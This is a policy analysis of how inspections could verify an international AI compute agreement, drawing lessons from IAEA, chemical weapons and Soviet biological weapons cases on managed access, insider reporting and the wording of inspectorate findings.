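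Fear that an inspection will find nothing seems the most general of these explanations, because it applies to any accuser, even one that has nothing to hide and is accusing a country without allies. Because governments had other tools, they could give in to this fear and still respond to their suspicions. Intelligence agencies add to the reluctance, since a request has to include supporting information, and the experts at Tucker's workshop expected anything shown to the Executive Council to leak. Delay makes the problem worse because, as Bertha points out, the longer governments wait, the more attention the first inspection will attract and the more people will expect of it.

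### When the host does the work

The IAEA's dispute with North Korea concerned two sites that might have held waste from making plutonium. In September 1992, North Korea let two IAEA officials into a building at one of them. Their hosts said it had a single storey, and the officials saw military equipment but nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures taken during construction later revealed a lower floor, hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. At the other site, workers had covered an apparent waste store with earth, erased the road and planted trees. Hans Blix, the agency's head, described both cases in a Security Council briefing that the IAEA (1993) published.

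The inspectors had good reason to look for waste instead of plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Inspectors of a secret AI program should likewise look for chips, power and cooling before looking for a file of model weights.

The agency first asked for another informal visit, which it hoped North Korea would find easier to accept. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from another government. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection. Blix argued that a government couldn't exempt a site by putting military equipment on it. He offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples. In an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former IAEA official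 recalls that pictures of the site before and after the planting persuaded the board to support the request. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea later suspended its withdrawal, and by March 1994 it had accepted inspections in principle at its seven declared sites, according to the IAEA, but the dispute was about undeclared sites. A deal with the United States that October froze its plutonium production and postponed the inspectors' access to those sites for years. The inspectors never got in, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

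Inspectors eventually got a partial answer about Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons. Iran had allowed visits to Parchin in 2005, but not to that building. When the agency asked to see it in early 2012, Iran refused, and satellite images then showed workers demolishing structures and removing soil around it.

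Iran did not agree to sampling until 2015, alongside its nuclear deal with the major powers. Iranian staff wiped surfaces to collect the samples without inspectors in the room, while the IAEA monitored them, reportedly by video. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, visited on 20 September and found the building empty and recently renovated. Critics in the US Congress complained that Iran was inspecting itself.

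In December 2015 the IAEA reported that the samples contained two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material at the site. The agency also found that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. It concluded that Iran's work there since 2012 had seriously undermined inspectors' ability to check the site.

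At Parchin, the delay of more than three years probably did more damage to the inspection than letting Iranian staff take the samples, which the IAEA was satisfied were authentic. Inspectors can let the host's staff do the physical work if the inspectors choose the spot, control the equipment, watch every step and arrive before anyone can rebuild the room. In North Korea in 1992, IAEA officials arrived early enough but saw only what their hosts showed them.

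### The host's best argument

Inspectors can be spies, or can help spies without knowing it. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs from 1991 to 1998, borrowed many of its staff from governments. From 1996 some of its inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units they suspected of moving evidence. This helped the inspections, but some of those units also protected Saddam Hussein. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' remote camera system without telling the commission. By then the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included Saddam's security forces. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM later in 1999 with a commission that employed its own staff.

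The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of the accusing state from the inspection team, but that state may send an observer if the host agrees. During a British mock inspection, the organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of secrets to uncover. The hosts shut the observer in a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something.

A host government has more to fear from inspections when a site holds AI, because a one-terabyte model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. But an inspector would struggle to copy the model during a visit, since writing a terabyte at 100 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours and an escort would notice. The more serious dangers are that an inspector leaves a device behind, as in Iraq, or remembers the layout and helps a rival plan sabotage.

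These dangers justify strict limits on what inspectors bring and see, but they don't justify closing a site to them completely. After trial inspections at British government sites, John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. The British trials are weaker evidence for AI sites, because the inspectors were looking for chemicals and the hosts weren't facing a real adversary.

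### Managed access for a classified data center

Suppose an AI agreement requires states to declare every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images show a new hall on an air base, with enough cooling for about 45 megawatts, and the government says it contains ordinary military computers. Inspectors could test this as follows:

1. The inspectorate writes down one question: does the hall hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents? It doesn't ask what the computers are for.
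2. Inspectors who already live in the country reach the gates within six hours of the notice. Under the chemical timetable they might take 48 hours. They check every vehicle that could carry a server, including private cars. In servers of eight, 10,000 H100 chips weigh about 160 tonnes, so the host would need a convoy to remove them.
3. The host covers screens, labels and racks and removes papers. Inspectors leave phones and other electronics outside, and the host may search them on the way in and out.
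4. Inspectors pick racks at random, and the host's technicians uncover enough of each to show what kind of chips it contains.
5. Inspectors compare the power entering the hall with what the racks could use, on a meter that both sides trust. A large gap could mean a hidden room.
6. If the host can't uncover a chosen rack, it has 24 hours to offer another way of answering the question, such as an X-ray image.

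Inspectors wouldn't have to open many racks. A hall of this size might hold 1,000, and 10,000 AI chips would fill about 313 of them at 32 chips each. If that many chips were there, inspectors who opened eight racks at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with AI chips. If they found one, they would have to open more racks to estimate the total. If all eight contained ordinary processors, the hall would be unlikely to hold 10,000 AI chips, and the host would have shown inspectors very little.

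The agreement should also define refusal in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to make reasonable efforts and has inspectors describe the host's cooperation afterwards, so the two sides can argue about what was reasonable. A short list of what counts as refusal would settle most cases.

| What the host does | What inspectors record |
|---|---|
| Covers screens and project names | Cooperation |
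| Keeps a chosen rack closed but allows an X-ray | Cooperation, if the image answers the question |
| Gives its own count, with no means of checking it | No answer |
| Replaces a chosen rack with another | Refusal |
| Keeps inspectors outside for more than 48 hours | Refusal, unless they confirm an emergency such as a fire |

If the government admits that the hall holds 30,000 AI chips and says its security exclusion covers them, inspectors can use the same visit to check the chips' serial numbers against the sealed list of excluded chips.

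Inspectors would have much more trouble finding out whether the chips had trained a forbidden model. A host could delete a training run in six hours, and the chemical rules even let it log off its computers before inspectors come in. Inspectors would need records that trusted hardware had made before the visit, and a defence ministry is unlikely to install that hardware in a secret site. They would also need computer specialists, and according to Tucker, the OPCW recruited no experts in forensic computing in 2002. Managed access therefore suits an agreement that limits chips much better than one that limits training.

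### Inspections that need no accuser

Governments that never request chemical inspections may not request AI inspections either. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They recommend a global network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Under their proposal, an anomaly in computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

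The proposal borrows from the organisation set up to monitor the nuclear test ban, which has sensors around the world. This precedent supports using sensors for monitoring better than it supports using them to trigger inspections. Under the test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, a sensor reading can't start an on-site inspection. A member has to request one, and 30 of the 51 members of the executive council have to approve it.

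The IAEA's experience also suggests that it isn't enough to let an agency request inspections without an accusation from another country. The IAEA can request a special inspection this way, but it has rarely done so. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria allowed one visit and then refused others for years, yet the IAEA didn't formally demand a special inspection. A rule that automatically triggered the demand might have helped, because officials could have told Syria that they had no choice.

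Automatic triggers would produce many false alarms. If a network checked 400 sites every month and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would raise 48 false alarms a year. Even if it also caught two sites that were cheating, 48 of the 50 alarms would be false. It would be sensible for an alarm to trigger a question first, and an inspection only if the answer failed to explain the reading. Automatic triggers would also miss a military site that ran on its own power and never appeared in the data.

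A simpler way to avoid accusing a government would be a right to inspect without giving a reason. In 1989 Britain proposed letting members of the future chemical weapons convention send inspectors to any civil or military site without alleging a breach. According to Asada, developing countries objected that this was too close to a challenge inspection and would mean more visits to their industry.

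European governments, together with the United States and the Soviet Union, had more success with inspections of troop movements. Under a 1986 agreement, a state could request an inspection if it doubted another state's compliance and gave its reasons. By 1994 the participants had dropped both conditions, which Asada thinks was probably because requests had become routine. The 1986 agreement was easier to accept because no state had to allow more than three inspections a year, and each could keep inspectors out of sensitive points.

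*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks for far more. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. A classified data center above that limit would have to admit inspectors or close. Challenge inspections would be one of several ways to find missing chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 22 kilowatts, so they could run in almost any office building or barracks, and inspectors could have a reason to enter one. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and each would also keep checking the other independently.

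The major powers would almost certainly reject this today. The draft acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist and that inspections could leak sensitive information. Governments might accept that risk if they believed, as the draft argues, that superintelligence could cause human extinction, but a government that sees AI mainly as a military advantage has no reason to accept it.

The powers would probably also reject automatic entry to military sites, because few leaders would agree to admit foreigners to a base whenever an alarm went off. They could more easily accept a rule that an alarm automatically triggers a question, since the host would only have to give an explanation. They might also agree to a small quota of managed visits, perhaps five a year, with the counting question fixed in advance. Each would know the most it could be asked to reveal and would get the same from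 its rival.

If a country had 50 plausible hiding places and inspectors picked five at random each year, a hidden cluster would have a 10 percent chance of being visited in a given year and about a 41 percent chance over five years. To do better, inspectors would need someone to tell them where to look.

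## Learning from people inside a secret program

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Leningrad institute that secretly worked on biological weapons, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He told Western governments where to look for the Soviet weapons. Western intelligence agencies had suspected the program for years, but had lacked a witness who could tell them what its buildings were for.

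### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that a British draft included on-site verification, which the United States and the Soviet Union removed. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program.

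The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven plants were kept ready for wartime and together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation whose sites often also did real medical work. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) attribute the convention's failure to detect the program to its lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports (*Governing dual-use technologies*).

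Pasechnik described the size of Biopreparat and its work on genetically engineered germs. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow protested about the program. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that officials decided to continue the cover-up. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." The papers also show that officials misled one another. The Politburo member in charge of military industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the program. A national authority could likewise file a false declaration in good faith because the military had lied to it.

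### Why the visits didn't settle the matter

In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes, including Pasechnik's. Their host was Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy chief, who moved to the United States the following year. According to his book *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the bus driver had orders not to hurry, and the institutes' directors filled the time with speeches and long lunches. The hosts warned visitors that entering some laboratories might mean weeks in quarantine, although Alibek had already had those laboratories disinfected.

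At one institute, a visitor shone a torch into a dark room and saw walls pitted by explosions. The guide said workmen's hammers had made the marks. In Leningrad, officials claimed that a mill for making fine powders was for grinding salt. At a virus institute in Siberia, the hosts kept the team on the ground floor, below laboratories that worked on smallpox and Ebola. Technical staff there admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them.

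The visitors left more suspicious than before, but Biopreparat told its superiors that the visitors could prove nothing. They had no treaty right to take samples or open a door, and months of negotiation over the terms had given their hosts time to clean up.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program had existed, and Russia agreed to more visits. Teams went to four civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and at several they found signs of past weapons work, such as hardened production halls. But Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Russia had also insisted on visiting Western sites in return, including two belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Those visits angered American industry, which contributed to Washington's decision in 2001 to reject an inspection protocol for the convention. Leitenberg noted in 2014 that three Russian military laboratories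 were still closed, so nobody outside could tell whether the work had stopped.

The defectors established that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but their knowledge went out of date after they left. Inspectors needed access or newer witnesses to find out what Russia did next.

### What insiders know

An insider can explain what a project is for. Satellites could photograph a Soviet fermentation plant, but the same tanks could have made vaccines or biological weapons. AI chips are just as ambiguous, but an engineer who had trained a model to attack computer networks would know its purpose.

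Insiders also know which records are false. Alibek carried two internal passports, one describing him as a civilian and the other giving his military rank. In a data center, an engineer could tell inspectors the number and date of a training job that the operator had logged under a false description. If trusted hardware had recorded hashes when the job ran, inspectors could demand the original data for that job instead of picking a job at random.

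Orders to mislead inspectors are the third kind of evidence, and often the most damaging. For example, a written instruction to move a rack before a visit rules out clerical error as the reason the rack is missing.

Even honest insiders see only part of a program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Biopreparat's staff, including its managers, lacked the clearance to learn about top-level decisions. The military officers who ran the program have never spoken about it except to deny it. Witnesses who were right about most things can still be wrong about others. Alibek wrote that Soviet scientists had adapted long-range missiles to carry germs by the 1970s, but Leitenberg reports that researchers found no evidence of such a warhead. Interviewers should therefore separate what a witness saw from what the witness heard from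 colleagues.

### What AI workers may lawfully report

AI companies have made it costly for employees to criticise them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Governments have since begun to protect whistleblowers, and the table shows the situation as of December 2026.

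| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company |
| EU whistleblower directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office and, in some cases, the public |
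| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law and substantial dangers to safety, health or national security | The company, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments left California's law covering fewer people than its sponsors first intended. A technician who installs chips would probably not qualify. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, which could exclude much of a secret government program.

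The EU rules are broader, and the AI Office has run an encrypted reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive doesn't affect national laws on classified information, and the AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

The American bill has been before Congress since May 2025. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), but warn that it doesn't cover staff of outside organisations that test a company's models. The bill also wouldn't stop an employer from threatening a foreign worker's visa, which is a serious omission because the industry has so many foreign researchers.

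The draft SAFE AI Act would create another group of insiders by placing government evaluators inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). These evaluators might well notice an undeclared training run, but they would report it to the Commerce Department rather than to international inspectors.

### Reports that lead back to the suspect

None of these laws protects someone who takes a state secret to an international inspectorate. American intelligence staff and contractors may complain to an inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees in Congress. If they tell a foreign inspector instead, they risk up to ten years in prison per count under the Espionage Act. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, to more than five years for sending one classified report to a news outlet. Britain's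 Official Secrets Act doesn't let defendants argue that they acted in the public interest.

A hotline at the national authority wouldn't help much to expose a government's own secret program. An engineer who called about an undeclared military cluster would be reporting it to an authority that answers to the government that hid it, and might be one of only a few dozen people who could have made the call. The hotline would still be useful against a company that was deceiving its government.

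Fear of prosecution could greatly reduce the number of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 people know about a hidden cluster and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year if reporting is safe. The chance of at least one report that year is about 78 percent. If the threat of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 14 percent. In a police state it could be far lower. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, yet 17 years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection.

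### A channel that could work

An AI treaty could give insiders a way to reach inspectors without going through their own government. It would need at least these parts:

1. **A narrow legal right.** Each state changes its secrecy laws so that anyone may tell the inspectorate about undeclared chips, false declarations and orders to mislead inspectors. The right doesn't cover model weights, training methods or military plans.
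2. **Routine private interviews.** Inspectors pick staff at random at every site and talk to each alone for the same length of time. If they interview 40 people, the government can't easily tell which one talked.
3. **Contact abroad.** The inspectorate keeps offices in several countries, where a researcher attending a conference could walk in, and accepts encrypted messages.
4. **Asylum.** Member states agree beforehand to admit informants and their families, because the inspectorate has no territory of its own. Informants get modest living costs, which don't rise with the importance of their claims.
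5. **Confidentiality.** Only two or three officials know an informant's name. Inspectors visit the suspected site as one of several, under a right to inspect without giving a reason.

Private interviews have to be routine because anyone who accepts a special invitation stands out as a possible informant. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a plant's staff, but only with government representatives present. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private and to take witnesses and their families out of the country. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms.

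Leaving the country doesn't always protect insiders either. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a London newspaper. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also relies on insiders. Whistleblowers would help locate hidden chips, and interviews with researchers would help enforce its ban on certain AI research. The treaty describes this as practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Its article on verifying the research ban would let the inspectorate interview current and former researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and monitor researchers' jobs and whereabouts.

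Those powers do more than the channel above to find people to question, but the article doesn't guarantee private interviews or give witnesses a way to leave. Researchers who accidentally discover something forbidden would report it to a domestic agency, which would pass the report on. Monitoring researchers' movements could backfire, since a government with access to the data could use it to stop a potential witness from leaving. In their verification proposals, Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs as one layer among several, which seems right.

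### When witnesses lie

An informant's false testimony helped start the Iraq War. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany and claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence passed his reports to the Americans under the code name Curveball. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the laboratories to the Security Council as fact. After the invasion, American investigators found that the laboratories had never existed, and in 2011 Janabi admitted he had made them up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

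American analysts could have caught the lie. Janabi had described trucks driving through one end of a warehouse, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. Some analysts took the wall to be an Iraqi deception. The Germans also kept the Americans from questioning Janabi properly. Another of Powell's sources on the laboratories was a defector. American military intelligence had labelled him a fabricator in May 2002, but the warning didn't reach the people writing the speech.

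Officials also neglected a witness who was largely right. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and former head of his weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. His defection led Iraq to hand over boxes of hidden documents. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 war. American officials later cited his defection as proof of Iraqi deceit but left out that statement. An inspectorate should record what witnesses say in a suspect's favour as carefully as it records accusations.

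Inspectors could also catch many false witnesses by using the rules given earlier for intelligence from rival governments, provided they can question the witnesses directly. They should be especially suspicious of documents, because AI can now produce convincing fake logs in minutes. A record that matches a hash made before the witness came forward is much harder to fake.

Governments may also plant informants. Leitenberg describes how the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that America was continuing its biological weapons program after President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the operation hadn't influenced their decision to break the Biological Weapons Convention, but it gave them a false reason to believe that the other side was cheating. If an AI treaty allowed five visits a year, a government could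 send a few false witnesses to make inspectors use them all on empty buildings. Inspectors should save some visits for sites that they find by other means.

The danger to families is harder to reduce. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 with a promise of pardon, and within days gunmen killed him and several relatives. Asylum helps only the relatives who can leave, and a government can stop them by withholding their passports. Inspectors should tell witnesses plainly about this limit, and should never press someone to talk if they can't get that person's family out.

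Governments will object most strongly to protecting people who disclose secrets. Their objection is reasonable, because an engineer who knows where the chips are may also know how to train the model, and a rival would pay well for that knowledge. Giving these people asylum in a country with no frontier AI program, and barring them from working for a competitor for a few years, would reduce this risk. The legal right to disclose could also be limited to facts that the government has already promised to declare. For example, staff at a site inside the security exclusion could report that the government had declared a false total, but not what the chips were used for.

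The United States and China would probably reject even this version at first. Either might accept the private interviews but refuse to change its secrecy laws, which would leave staff at its military sites with little protection. Other countries could still take in defectors on their own, as Britain took in Pasechnik, and pass on what they learn. But inspectors would then receive the testimony from a government with its own interests, so they should insist on meeting the witness.

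## Deciding what to conclude and how to respond when the authority is not believed

An inspectorate that doubts a declaration must still state a conclusion, and the treaty's members must then decide how to respond. Many governments will read only the summary sentence, so its wording matters. The IAEA has written such sentences for decades, and readers can easily mistake its narrowest conclusions for its broadest.

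### How the IAEA words its conclusions

For 2024, the IAEA reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. All of these conclusions contain the phrase "remained in peaceful activities", but they don't all cover the same material.

| What "remained in peaceful activities" | States | What the conclusion leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material | 75 | Little, unless the IAEA is mistaken |
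| Declared nuclear material | 92 | Whether the state has undeclared material |
| Items under safeguards | 3 (India, Israel and Pakistan) | Everything else, including nuclear weapons |
| Material in selected facilities, unless the state lawfully withdrew it | 5 (the nuclear-weapon states) | Every other facility, including weapons plants |
| No conclusion | 15 | Everything |

A newspaper could accurately use the same phrase about Morocco and the United States. But the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared material anywhere in Morocco, which received the broadest conclusion for the first time that year, while in the United States it had selected one storage site. The agency's workload figures can add to the confusion. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, which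 sounds as if inspectors checked every country in the same way.

Even a state that receives the conclusion on "declared nuclear material" can be in breach of its agreement. Iran must have been among the 92 states in that row, because it had no Additional Protocol in force and the 15 states without a conclusion all had a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Yet in June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places. Both findings can be right, because the conclusion for 2024 covered only what Iran had declared.

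The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that for 2025 the IAEA again gave 75 states the broadest conclusion but drew no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The IAEA also withheld the broadest conclusion from Ukraine, because conditions outside the government's control kept inspectors from verifying some material, though it found nothing there to suggest a weapons risk. A list of states without the broadest conclusion would group Ukraine with Iran, so a finding also needs to include who or what prevented the check.

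### Wording for an AI finding

An AI inspectorate would do better to copy the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This June report on Iran separates what inspectors saw, what they estimated and what they could not check. It records that inspectors had just visited the Bushehr power station. They estimated from earlier inspections and operating records that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and they had verified 432.9 kg of that. The report lists five things the agency cannot verify a year later, including the size of the uranium stockpile. The IAEA also says it doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is.

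For the country in the earlier chip balance, which had received 5 million AI chips, an annual finding could read:

> Inspectors accounted for 4.75 million of the 5 million chips. The state excluded another 150,000 at six military sites, which inspectors did not enter. Nobody has accounted for the remaining 100,000, and the state has 30 days to explain them. Inspectors checked what the chips were computing at 12 of the 310 declared sites. They found no undeclared cluster, but if one with 32,000 chips had existed, they would have had only about a 60 percent chance of finding it. The inspectorate cannot confirm that the declaration is complete.

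The draft says inspectors "found no undeclared cluster" and, in the same sentence, gives the chance that they would have found one if it existed. Without that figure, the statement would be equally true if the inspectors had never looked. A government might fairly object that publishing the figure tells a cheating state how likely it is to escape detection. The inspectorate could instead publish a range and give members the exact estimate in confidence.

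The accused government will also press for softer wording, perhaps "the inspectorate continues its evaluation". The IAEA uses a similar phrase for dozens of states that it doesn't suspect of anything, so the wording wouldn't reveal that this government is under suspicion. A fixed set of sentences, agreed before any government is under suspicion, would leave less to negotiate. The inspectorate should also be free to draw no conclusion, as the IAEA does for the 15 states whose old arrangements give it too little access.

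### How much an alarm or a clean result is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden AI program. Suppose also that inspectors would detect such a program 60 percent of the time and would raise a false alarm about an honest state 5 percent of the time. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI inspections.

Out of 1,000 states like this, 200 would have a program and 800 would not. Inspectors would catch 120 of the 200 and wrongly accuse 40 of the 800, so 120 of their 160 accusations, or 75 percent, would be correct. Of the 840 states with a clean result, 80, or about 10 percent, would be hiding a program.

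Suppose the national authorities can prevent half of the detections, for instance by delaying visits until the chips are gone. The answers then depend on whether inspectors notice the interference.

| Situation | Result | Hiding a program | Honest | Chance of a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | Alarm | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| No blocking | Clean | 80 | 760 | 10% |
| Half blocked, unnoticed | Alarm | 60 | 40 | 60% |
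| Half blocked, unnoticed | Clean | 140 | 760 | 16% |
| Half blocked, recorded as refusals | Alarm | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Half blocked, recorded as refusals | Refusal | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Half blocked, recorded as refusals | Clean | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Unnoticed blocking makes a clean result less reassuring. It also makes an alarm less convincing, because it reduces the number of true alarms but not the number of false ones. An accused government could then point out that two in five alarms are false.

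If inspectors record refusals separately instead of counting those visits as clean, a clean result stays as informative as before, and a refusal is as worrying as an alarm. The table assumes that 5 percent of honest states also refuse, to protect ordinary secrets. If 20 percent of them did, a refusal would raise the chance of a program only to 27 percent. The narrow questions and managed visits described earlier give honest states fewer reasons to refuse, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of a program.

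A second alarm based on independent evidence would raise the original 75 percent to about 97 percent. A second clean result would lower the original 10 percent to about 4 percent, but only if inspectors also looked in new places.

Governments will also start with different suspicions. After an alarm, an ally that began by putting the chance of cheating at 2 percent would raise it to about 20 percent, while a rival that began at 50 percent would raise it to 92 percent. Both estimates would be reasonable. Trapp reports that some negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted each government to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it, and the treaty text stayed rather vague on the question. An AI inspectorate should publish its evidence and error rates and let members judge compliance themselves, since they will do so anyway.

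How much certainty a response requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If ignoring a hidden program does four times as much harm as an unnecessary inspection, another inspection is worthwhile once the chance of a hidden program passes 20 percent. If punishing an innocent state does four times as much harm as letting a guilty one off, punishment is justified only above 80 percent. With those values, one alarm justifies more inspections but not punishment, and two independent alarms justify both.

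### From questions to countermeasures

The chemical and nuclear treaties already have most of the responses an AI agreement would need. In rough order of severity, they are:

| Response | Votes at the OPCW | Votes at the IAEA | How a state can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a deadline | None for one member's question; 28 of 41 for a demand by the Executive Council | Majority of board members voting | It sends an empty answer |
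| More inspections | None for a challenge inspection, but 31 of 41 can block it | Majority of board members voting, to declare access "essential and urgent" | It keeps inspectors out |
| Public statement that the declaration can't be confirmed | None for the Secretariat's own report | None for the report, but the board decides when to release it | It lobbies for softer wording |
| Loss of rights | Council's recommendation, then two thirds of all members voting | Board's recommendation, then two thirds of all members voting | It finds allies for just over a third of the votes |
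| Referral to the UN Security Council | 28 of 41 in the Council, or two thirds of all members voting | Majority of board members voting | It can't veto the referral, but a permanent member can veto what follows |
| Countermeasures by other parties | None | None | It threatens to retaliate |

The nuclear rules come from the agency's statute, printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The penalties for chemical weapons are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*.

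The outcome of a vote can depend on whether abstentions count. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The OPCW's Council needs two thirds of its whole membership, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. Under that rule, the finding against Iran would have needed 24 of the board's 35 votes and would have failed. Many governments prefer not to offend a major power in public and may abstain, so an AI council should count only votes for and against.

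Questions about compliance work better when every state gets them each year, because being asked one is then not an accusation. *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021) recommends that the OPCW's Council review compliance more systematically and use its clarification procedures more often. The inspectorate can also warn a state which conclusion it will soon be unable to draw. In January 2026 the IAEA wrote to Iran that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material.

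Deadlines don't prevent long delays. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency's board complained in November 2024, after "numerous interactions" since 2019, that Iran had not taken the urgent steps demanded in June. The board found Iran in breach seven months later. A government could train several generations of AI models in six years, so an AI treaty would need to limit each step to weeks.

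A public statement is the easiest of the stronger responses, and no state should be able to vote it down. The IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran was for official use only until the board released it six days later. That was quick, but a board friendlier to the accused state could take longer. An AI treaty could give the head of the inspectorate the right to publish such reports without the board's approval.

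Suspending a state's rights under an agreement hurts it only if it values those rights. Syria kept its chemical bombs even after it lost its vote at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members of an AI agreement could instead withhold chips, chip-making equipment or the inspectorate's data on rival countries. Losing that data might hurt a major power most, since it probably signed mainly to have its rival inspected.

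The IAEA's statute requires its board to report a breach to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006. When it found Iran in breach again in June 2025, it again did not refer the case immediately. A binding Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions, so the United States or China could block sanctions against itself.

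When the Security Council approved the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, it got around the veto by agreeing on the penalty in advance. The old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto favoured the accuser. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China called their return invalid and Iran still hasn't given inspectors the access they want. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement, but a major power would have to accept it before knowing who might be accused.

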